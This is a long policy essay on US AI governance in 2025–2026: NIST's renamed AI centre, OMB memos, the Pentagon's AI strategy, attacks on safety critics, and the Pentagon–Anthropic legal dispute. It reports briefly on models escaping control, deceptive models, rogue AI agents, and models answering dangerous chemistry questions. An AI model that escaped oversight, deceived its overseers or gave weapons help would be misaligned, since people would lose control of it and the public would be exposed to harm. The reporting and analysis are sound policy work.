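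In May 2026 NIST also dropped the word "Safety" from the consortium's name, citing order 14179 and the AI Action Plan. It invited new members with "relevant technical capabilities" and told existing ones to sign an amendment. Some safety work survived in the six task groups. NIST was restarting the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Another group would develop tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts, which is broad enough to include harm to the public.

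A third group would work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on bias effects, misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. The group's stated goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Misinformation returned to the agenda a year after work on labelling fakes lost its place there, but NIST now wants to protect analysts who read a model's summaries, and it has no similar task group for job applicants whom a biased model turns down.

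The administration also planned changes to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a 2023 guide that organisations use to identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems. The AI Action Plan called for NIST to delete the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but left its material on safety, security and reliability alone. Because the framework is voluntary, deleting a topic removes no legal duty, though a company's risk officer who wants to spend money on checking for misinformation, for example, can no longer cite federal guidance as the reason.

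### The budget office's two memos

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how they may use AI in their own work. In March 2024, Biden's OMB issued the memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Trump's OMB replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, "Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust". The summary in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) lists removing bureaucratic barriers among the new memo's purposes. The new title drops "risk management" and adds "accelerating", and the titles alone would suggest that the safeguards were removed too.

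OMB kept most of the safeguards in its 2024 memo. That memo had separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety. OMB merged these into one category, "high-impact" AI, which still covers both, according to Mondaq's comparison of the memos. Before an agency uses a high-impact system, it must test the system and assess its likely effects, including effects on privacy, according to ML Strategies. Afterwards, it must monitor the system and keep humans in a position to oversee it. In health care, the law firm Winston & Strawn lists patient diagnosis and the allocation of care under public insurance among the high-impact uses. An agency that wants software to help decide who gets treatment must run a test that simulates the expected real-world results.

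Agencies had a year to comply. An agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact AI that doesn't comply, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Hunton, another law firm, pointed out that contracts must also comply with the safeguards and let agencies keep checking a system's performance and risks, so the safeguards affect companies too. Here the burden of proof still lies with whoever wants to use the AI, whereas the review under order 14179 had put it on defenders of safety rules.

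An agency's chief AI officer can exempt a small, short pilot project from the requirements, provided people can opt out where possible and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or impede critical operations, as Winston & Strawn explained. Because the officer's job includes promoting AI, the officer has an incentive to grant waivers generously. But the agency must publish each waiver and report it to OMB, so outsiders can at least count them. The 2024 memo also allowed waivers on similar grounds.

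The clearest loss was for objections about discrimination. In 2024, OMB required agencies to look for algorithmic discrimination in systems that affect people's rights, and to reduce it where they found it. M-25-21 still requires agencies to test whether a benefits system gives wrong answers, but it has no separate requirement to check whether the system gives worse answers to one group than another. An agency could still raise that problem when it assesses the system's effects on civil rights.

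A few things may explain why so much survived a change of president. The 2024 memo rested partly on two statutes that Trump could not revoke, the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act. The requirements also apply to agencies, so few companies had reason to lobby against them. And a department that wrongly cuts off someone's medical care has to answer for it, regardless of competition with China.

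### The Pentagon's strategy

Neither OMB memo covers AI in national security systems. For those, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026), sent senior leaders and commanders a strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. He began by quoting order 14179 on "global Artificial Intelligence (AI) dominance" and told the department to become an "AI-first" force. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins".

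In the next lines, Hegseth wrote that the department "must accept" that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment. In a memo about AI, the natural meaning is the technical one, which concerns a system's goals. But elsewhere in the memo he used "aligned" and "aligns" only for policies that match one another, so he may have meant that offices should stop waiting for everyone to agree. The difference matters because a general might reasonably accept untidy coordination but refuse a targeting system that misreads orders. On either reading, Hegseth told his staff to accept the conclusion without giving an estimate of either risk.

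His instructions are less ambiguous than that sentence. Under the heading of a "wartime approach to blockers", he listed things that slow AI down, including "test and evaluation and certification" and authorisations to operate, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. The Pentagon could therefore count a security approval as a blocker, even though CAISI was receptive to cybersecurity objections. A monthly Barrier Removal Board would have the authority to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, including testing rules that the department wrote for itself.

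Hegseth also shifted the burden of proof within the department. Anyone who refuses a data request from its chief AI office has seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. He asked for measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on the mission, but not of accidents or errors.

Companies that sell to the Pentagon face new terms too. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of public release and made this a "primary procurement criterion", which leaves little time for testing before military use. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) highlighted this criterion for contractors, along with the board's power to waive requirements. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services would have to permit "any lawful use", so that a company's usage policy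 could not rule out lawful military applications. This requirement became the subject of the department's dispute with Anthropic.

The strategy's only new test of model behaviour concerns politics. Under a heading on "Responsible AI" that begins "Out with Utopian Idealism", Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning" and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. He kept the term "Responsible AI" but changed its meaning. The Pentagon had used it to mean making sure that its systems were reliable and that people could govern them.

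Hegseth also announced the strategy in a speech, promising "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". In the department's account of the speech, carried by Air University, an Air Force college, the writer went further, describing "eliminating naysayers" as a key to advancing AI and defining them as people whose work is meant to put barriers in the way. Test engineers might think that definition includes them. The strategy itself threatens procedures more than people, but an engineer who has read both documents could well hesitate before reporting that a system isn't ready.

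Hegseth's case for speed includes good arguments for quicker testing. Some approvals take a long time for reasons unrelated to danger, and relying on software that is years out of date also puts troops at risk. Frequent updates can repair faults sooner. But the strategy would be easier to defend if it had set a minimum that the board could not waive.

### Have safety thresholds fallen?

Before Hegseth's memo, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that military adoption was already lowering safety standards. They started from the question "How safe is safe enough?", which engineers answer with a risk threshold, a level of risk above which somebody has to act. Their model is Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the analysis of nuclear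 risk. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year in a population of a million, because people already accept about that much risk in daily life.

Starr thought engineers should calculate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that with AI the same people now do both. No public body has set a threshold for acceptable risk, so companies and AI safety organisations set their own, which they justify by an arms race with China and by speculative "existential" risks. These groups also use safety engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" more loosely than engineers do, so a system can appear to have passed checks that were never done. Khlaaf and Myers West expect this to weaken the United States, because adversaries can exploit unreliable models in weapons and infrastructure.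 They also expect it to harm civilians, because military safety standards often set a precedent for civilian ones.

Hegseth's strategy supports part of this argument. As they had predicted, he cited the race to justify waiving requirements, and he named testing as one of the obstacles. The rest of their argument fits less well. They hold people who warn of existential risk partly responsible for the lower standards, but Hegseth didn't appeal to such warnings, and if he did mean alignment in the technical sense, he was dismissing them. A waiver also can't lower a threshold that doesn't exist, and by their own account nobody has set one for AI. The evidence so far shows that the board has permission to waive tests. Data on how often it has done so, and for what, would be much better evidence of harm.

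Starr's career also complicates the claim about arms races, since it suggests that a country can be in one and still ask how safe is safe enough. He helped build the atomic bomb, approved of its use against Japan, and developed his thresholds during the Cold War.

Supporters of the new remits can reply that "AI safety" was never a clear assignment. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves complain that the term has come to have "a multitude of definitions". An instruction to test whether models can help with chemical weapons gives scientists a more specific task. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the questions are realistic and have answers that could be used for good or harm, and the developers keep them private so that models can't learn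 them in advance.

Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half correctly. The best reached about 67 percent. More worryingly, models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The narrower remit produced this specific, unwelcome finding about commercial products.

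The reply explains some omissions better than others. Loss of control is hard to test, at least compared with chemistry. Discrimination is easier to test, because an agency can count how often a system rejects applicants from each group, yet CAISI's remit leaves it out too. A preference for testable risks therefore can't be the whole explanation. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry and that the company could build the same sort of test in any field officials cared about. Scale sells evaluations, so he has an interest in making the second claim, but it is probably true. DualChem also has no pass mark. It can show that one model gives more dangerous help than another, but someone still has to decide what level is acceptable.

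### CAISI in late 2026

CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the change came after Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's term for AI in September 2026, and that some experts consider the term "more aspirational than accurate". The tasks listed on NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are nearly word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

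The US center for AI safety is in a weak position. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (PYMNTS, 2026), and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass companies. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

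The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain systems no longer appeared. The first claim is too sweeping, because NIST lists a good deal of recent work by the centre, including an agreement to help test AI that agencies buy. In November the centre also put out draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. The draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 2027. But the models whose assessments NIST features by name, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, are both Chinese, so the public can more easily read how the centre rates China's systems than how it rates America's. Secrecy may explain some of this, because Trump ordered classified tests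 of frontier models in June.

Loss of control has meanwhile returned to the centre's work through accident planning. The AI Action Plan directed NIST to prepare for AI failures, and the slides for a May 2026 workshop open with that passage (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). The resulting report, as described in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), includes harm from an AI system's "unintended actions" among the incidents. In October the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

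The centre still exists at the discretion of the commerce secretary. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would prevent a commerce secretary from abolishing the centre, though not from renaming it again.

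## How critics come to be treated as opponents of the nation

An official who rejects a safety objection can argue with the objection or with the person who raised it. Since 2025, officials and their allies have made four charges against people who raise safety objections:

- self-interest: they want rules that would hurt their rivals;
- irrational fear: they have panicked about a technology they should welcome;
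- disloyalty: they put something else above their country;
- service to a foreign power: they help a rival state, knowingly or not.

The charge of self-interest can be a fair argument on the merits, because a rule that would crush small companies and spare the large one that proposed it has a defect. The charge of irrational fear is open to evidence, since people can try to estimate how likely the feared event is. Accusing critics of disloyalty or of serving a foreign power attacks their right to object. A model that helps people make weapons is just as dangerous when a disloyal person points it out, but an audience that believes the accusation has no reason to keep listening.

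### Self-interest and fear

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company who had just published an essay on optimism and "appropriate fear" about AI. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's own advantage, and Vance had voiced the same suspicion about large firms in his Paris speech. Sacks added that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

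The first accusation has the same weakness as Vance's suspicion, because California's law on frontier models applies to the largest developers, as Biden's reporting duty did. The second, about the states, is harder to believe. Legislators from both parties have sponsored AI bills, and three months later Sacks himself was worrying about the prospect of 1,200 state AI laws. One company is unlikely to have inspired that many.

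Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks had accused Anthropic of greed and scaremongering, but the reply from Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was partly a declaration of loyalty. His statement said that the company and the administration wanted the same thing, including that "America advances and secures its lead in AI development" (reposted by Crypto News Navigator). He also aligned himself with Vance, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

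Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, made the charge of self-interest at greater length in *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*, published by The Daily Wire in May 2026. Anthropic had released a policy paper in which, by Leamer's account, it urged the United States to build a strong safety regime at home and then negotiate with China from that position. Leamer replied that only Anthropic could navigate such a "regulatory thicket". He also disputed the company's view that the contest depends on having the most intelligent models. Most businesses don't need the best model, he wrote, and one with 80 percent of the capability at 20 percent of the cost will win far more customers. He argued that China could therefore win by flooding the world with good-enough AI, and that restrictions on open models would hurt American start-ups and universities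 while protecting Anthropic.

These are arguments about policy, and Anthropic could answer them with evidence about costs and customers. Leamer conceded that Anthropic's worry about open models, whose users can strip out the safeguards, "has merit". But near the end he predicted that the company's approach would help America's adversaries and reduce the country's influence, and then wrote, "Maybe that is what Anthropic wants." He gave no evidence for this, and it contradicts his main argument that Anthropic is trying to dominate the American market, because a company with that aim would gain little from America's decline.

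At Davos in January 2026, Sacks accused critics of irrational fear, warning that a "fit of pessimism" could make the country lose the AI race (Fortune (2026)). His examples were the state laws and a call by Vermont senator Bernie Sanders to halt the construction of data centres. A critic can't easily be guilty of both this and the fear-mongering Sacks had alleged in October, because a fear-monger spreads alarm for gain, while someone in a fit of pessimism really is alarmed. Showing that a critic is sincere does not rebut the charge of panic.

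### The Sanders panel

Sanders also became the person most often accused of serving a foreign power. On 29 April 2026 he held a public discussion at the Capitol about AI as a threat to human existence. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) quotes him as saying that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". The speakers included the American physicist Max Tegmark and two Chinese academics who joined online: Zeng Yi, dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University.

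Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked the event two days beforehand. He wrote that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and compared this to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president (Domino Theory). He added that "the real threat to AI safety" was any country other than the United States setting the global standard (Responsible Statecraft).

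Bessent's remark about standards is a defensible policy position, since American rules might well be better than Chinese ones, but it does not answer the panel. According to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), the speakers wanted scientists from both countries to set standards together, and nobody proposed leaving the job to Beijing. Bessent kept the term "AI safety" but treated foreign rules as the danger, so a harmful American system would no longer count as the main threat.

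Doug Kelly made a more direct accusation. He heads the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded group that has also advertised against state AI laws. Kelly said there was a coordinated Chinese propaganda push to turn Americans against data centres, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it" by calling for more regulation (Transformer). An article from AEI, a conservative think tank, similarly described Sanders as giving China "unwitting assistance". Others went further. A Daily Wire news story by Stoll was headlined *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security in a television interview, according to the aggregator Particle News.

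The claim about propaganda had some basis. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* reported that outlets controlled by China, Russia and Iran were promoting American campaigns against data centres, and voters ought to know that. But a hostile government can promote a view that is correct, and people can hold that view without having seen the propaganda. Evidence of influence would have to show that Sanders had changed his position after contact with these outlets. The Free Beacon's evidence that the campaign had "made inroads" with him was that he planned to appear with the Chinese academics.

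Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, had a better argument. He pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up, and asked why China should get a say in American rules while it shut American companies out (Fox News). It is also fair to ask how freely a professor at a Chinese state university can speak about AI policy. Xue told the panel that the idea of a race between the two countries was "inaccurate", a view that suits his government, but listeners can test that claim against China's published plans regardless of who makes it.

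Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could sit down too (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). He had a better example on 14 May, when Bessent announced at a summit in Beijing that the United States and China were discussing AI guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026).

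Unlike Sanders, Bessent was negotiating for the government, and he said China was willing to talk because America was ahead. Still, the episode makes it hard to argue that discussing AI safety with Chinese experts is disloyal in itself. In Hallin's terms, the subject moved into legitimate controversy when a cabinet member took it up, although Sanders had proposed much the same thing two weeks earlier.

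### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Sanders faced insults, while Anthropic lost business. The court papers in Anthropic's case give an unusually full record of how a safety objection turned into a charge of disloyalty. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means weapons that select and kill targets without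 a human decision.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on its use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The first is an engineering objection, while the second is partly political because it concerns what the law ought to forbid. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

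Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are inconsistent, because Claude can't be both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

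On 26 February Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and called its position "fundamentally incompatible with American principles". He barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic and gave the Pentagon six months to move to "a better and more patriotic service". OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026).

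Neither post mentions China. Trump and Hegseth appealed to patriotism without framing AI as a race, and they mixed that appeal with ordinary partisan abuse. Hostility to a company they saw as left-wing could therefore explain some of what they did.

In a 2010 law, Congress defined "supply chain risk" as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the Pentagon's own instructions referred to foreign intelligence services and terrorists. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memo putting Anthropic in this category, and Hegseth formally made the designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued on 9 March, filing in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes.

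### Who may limit a military use

The government's main argument is about who commands the military. The armed forces answer to the president, who answers to voters, but a software company answers to neither. If every supplier could forbid lawful uses of its products, officers would have to check terms of service before an operation. Michael said that Anthropic had offered, at a meeting in December 2025, to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called in real time, which he took as a demand for "an approval role". Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement (WFMD). On that account, the Pentagon had no plans to exceed Anthropic's limits but objected to a private company setting them.

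Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, put the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

The government also argued that Claude itself was a risk. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a battle. Justice Department lawyers later told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect them as it would a piece of hardware. AI safety researchers often say much the same. But the argument applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining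 claim was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Michael pointed to an unnamed executive who had questioned Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object. Former senior security officials who supported Anthropic in court accepted that the government could choose another product, but said it could not punish a company for "conscientious beliefs regarding the dangers of certain uses of its system" (quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law).

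Thayer and the former officials agree that Anthropic could refuse the contract and that the Pentagon could take its business elsewhere. They disagree about whether the government could then label the company a danger to the nation.

### Two courts on the motive

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. To show unlawful retaliation, Anthropic had to prove that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had said nothing in public.

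The government said it would have, but Lin didn't believe it. The two restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the quarrel reached the press. Michael's memo said the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic also refuted the memo's main technical claim by showing that it had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new model, Mythos. Lin wrote in the order that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

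The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the other statute, a 2018 law on supply chain security, and upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one on 25 September. In April it had refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime purchasing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

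Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It added that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". A company that challenges such a decision therefore has a heavy burden of proof.

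The two courts disagree about why officials acted against Anthropic. On Lin's reading, officials punished the company for objecting in public and gave their reason when they talked of betrayal, while on the majority's reading that talk only accompanied a contract dispute. The timing doesn't show which is right, because Anthropic refused the term and published its refusal on the same day. The memo's complaints about the press favour Lin's reading, and so does the breadth of the ban, since a dispute over military contract terms doesn't explain why the federal housing regulator had to stop using Claude.

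On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling against the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott remained in force.

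### Whether critics went quiet

Accusing some critics of disloyalty can silence others, as may have happened after the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954. Lin found that the government meant to make "a public example" of Anthropic, which is a way to deter others.

The clearest effects were commercial. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products (Law360, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). But a contractor can stop buying Claude without changing what it says about AI safety.

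There is less evidence about the effect on speech. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would chill "professional debate". The government did not dispute that its actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking out, but that legal test doesn't require proof that anyone actually stopped speaking.

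Many people did speak up for Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists supporting briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, four large technology trade associations, retired military officers, 149 former judges, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians. Some still took precautions. The OpenAI and Google employees filed "in their personal capacities", and a company can support a trade association's brief without signing its own.

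Anthropic also kept speaking publicly. The government told the court that the company "continues to speak freely", and in July Anthropic backed the employees' letter on pacing AI development. Lin answered that her injunction had shielded the company since March, so its conduct is weak evidence of how a company would behave with the full penalties in force.

The other suppliers' silence is also hard to interpret. By Hegseth's account, they had never objected to unrestricted lawful use, so fear of being punished like Anthropic can't explain why they were quiet before February. They may have agreed with the Pentagon or simply wanted the work. OpenAI may have made its quick deal because it feared similar punishment, saw an opportunity or was satisfied with the terms. In an internal memo, Amodei reportedly called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

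The court record contains almost no evidence on whether government officials and researchers were deterred from speaking. The scientist who asked WIRED for anonymity in March 2025 feared reprisal almost a year before the Anthropic dispute, so that fear had other causes. A better test would compare how statements about AI risks changed after February 2026 at companies with and without large federal contracts. If only the contractors became more cautious, that would be good evidence of deterrence. The court papers contain no such comparison and consist mostly of testimony from people who were willing to speak.

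## How objections gain a hearing by being restated as security or child protection

Critics who want to avoid an argument about loyalty can restate an objection in terms officials accept. They usually claim that an AI system could do harm, then tie that harm to a goal officials already have, such as network security or child safety. This tends to attract allies who care about that goal but may care little about the original worry. An agency or legislature then usually adopts a measure that serves the goal but is narrower than what the critics first asked for.

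### From a licence to a weapons test

The fear that AI systems could themselves become dangerous has gone through all four steps since 2023. In May of that year, Altman proposed licences and a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape. In October, Biden's order tied the fear to national defence by listing evasion of human control beside biological weapons and cyberattacks and basing its reporting requirement on a defence law.

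The allies were people who wanted to keep China behind. An April 2025 essay in UnHerd, a British online magazine, described a faction of national security hawks who would put AI systems through "rigorous national security evaluations" if given the chance. A hawk could want such tests to learn what weapons AI might give an enemy, without believing that a model would ever escape.

The narrower measure came in June 2025, when Lutnick told the renamed CAISI to test for "demonstrable" risks. By then the licence, the reporting duty and the explicit concern with deceptive models were gone, leaving only a voluntary test of what a malicious person could do with a model.

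The link to national security probably protected the weapons tests, since NIST had stopped asking its partners for work on fairness that same spring. But the administration also disliked the fairness work for partisan reasons, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

Dan Hendrycks, who advises Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang, who was running Scale AI. The paper separates "tame" problems, which have clear boundaries and criteria for success, from "wicked" ones, which are open-ended and often get new complications from each attempted solution. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is tame, while getting many countries to keep dangerous models from terrorists is wicked. For loss of control, the tame problem is making today's models follow instructions,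 and the wicked one is steering a population of AIs that evolve rapidly as they take over AI research. An agency can fund and finish a tame task, so officials are likely to pick that part of an objection, which helps explain why the resulting measures are narrower than the objection itself.

A narrow measure can widen again. In May 2026, 32 House members from both parties wrote to the national cyber director about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find software flaws faster than companies could patch them. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quotes their letter as saying that the lesson "is not limited to cybersecurity or to just one company". The members wanted agencies to be able to recognise important new capabilities as they appear, and they asked for more defenders to get access to Mythos and a similar OpenAI model. Wider access is sensible because defenders need to find the flaws before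 attackers do, but a worry about a dangerous capability had partly become a request to share it more widely.

### Chips, weights and Chinese models

Training a frontier model takes so many advanced chips that a government that controls the chips can limit who trains one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium. They want governments to track shipments and inventories, and to use chips that can report their location, to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. Mast's chip-location bill uses much the same idea, but he promoted it as a way to win the arms race with China.

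People who fear losing control of AI have their own reasons to support export controls. Fewer chips abroad mean fewer developers who might be reckless, and the leading country has a larger margin that it can use to be cautious, as in the Armstrong model. China hawks support the same controls because they weaken a rival.

The Biden administration's chip export controls of October 2022 may have been motivated by both AI safety and national security. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the preparatory work to a few people, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Ben Buchanan, who became a White House adviser. Matheny's earlier career doesn't prove that the controls were a safety measure, because a government worried only about Chinese weapons would also have had reason to restrict the same chips.

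Protecting model weights also appeals to both groups. A thief gets the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly concerned with theft by rogue actors, while the hawks in UnHerd's account are concerned with China and might add criminal penalties for sharing restricted AI information with Chinese organisations. The hawks would also discourage American companies from releasing open models, which brings them into conflict with firms like Meta.

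Tests of Chinese models are even easier to justify, because they require nothing from American companies. Axios reported in May 2026 that the Commerce Department had tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and found it about eight months behind the best American models. That result is useful for tracking the AI race, but it is little help in judging whether the model is dangerous.

An UnHerd essay divided the hawks into those who would "Accelerate America" and those who would "Obstruct China". The accelerators wanted faster permits and fewer rules, while the obstructors wanted evaluations, secrecy about training methods and tighter chip controls. Some obstructors went further and would have the United States restrain its own work on superintelligence in return for a verifiable agreement. The essay argued that officials lean towards obstruction when they think advanced AI is dangerous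 in itself, because there is no point in beating Beijing to a system nobody can control. If so, safety advocates have natural allies only among the obstructors.

Those who want to restrict chip sales to China have not won consistently. The administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. By May 2026 it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the more powerful H200, according to Lawder. In November it tightened the rules again, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping. When officials justify a control by the American lead, its security depends on how they define that lead. Sacks defines it as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips.

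### Safety advocates in the race

Some of the people most worried about AI have also argued for racing China to build it. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electricity to beat China. Transformer points out that he then started a hedge fund, which reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He may well believe the argument, but he also stands to gain if governments act on it.

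Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" in which a group of allied countries would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian governments could then share in AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, or else face a superior military equipped with AI. The plan depends on the allies staying ahead in AI.

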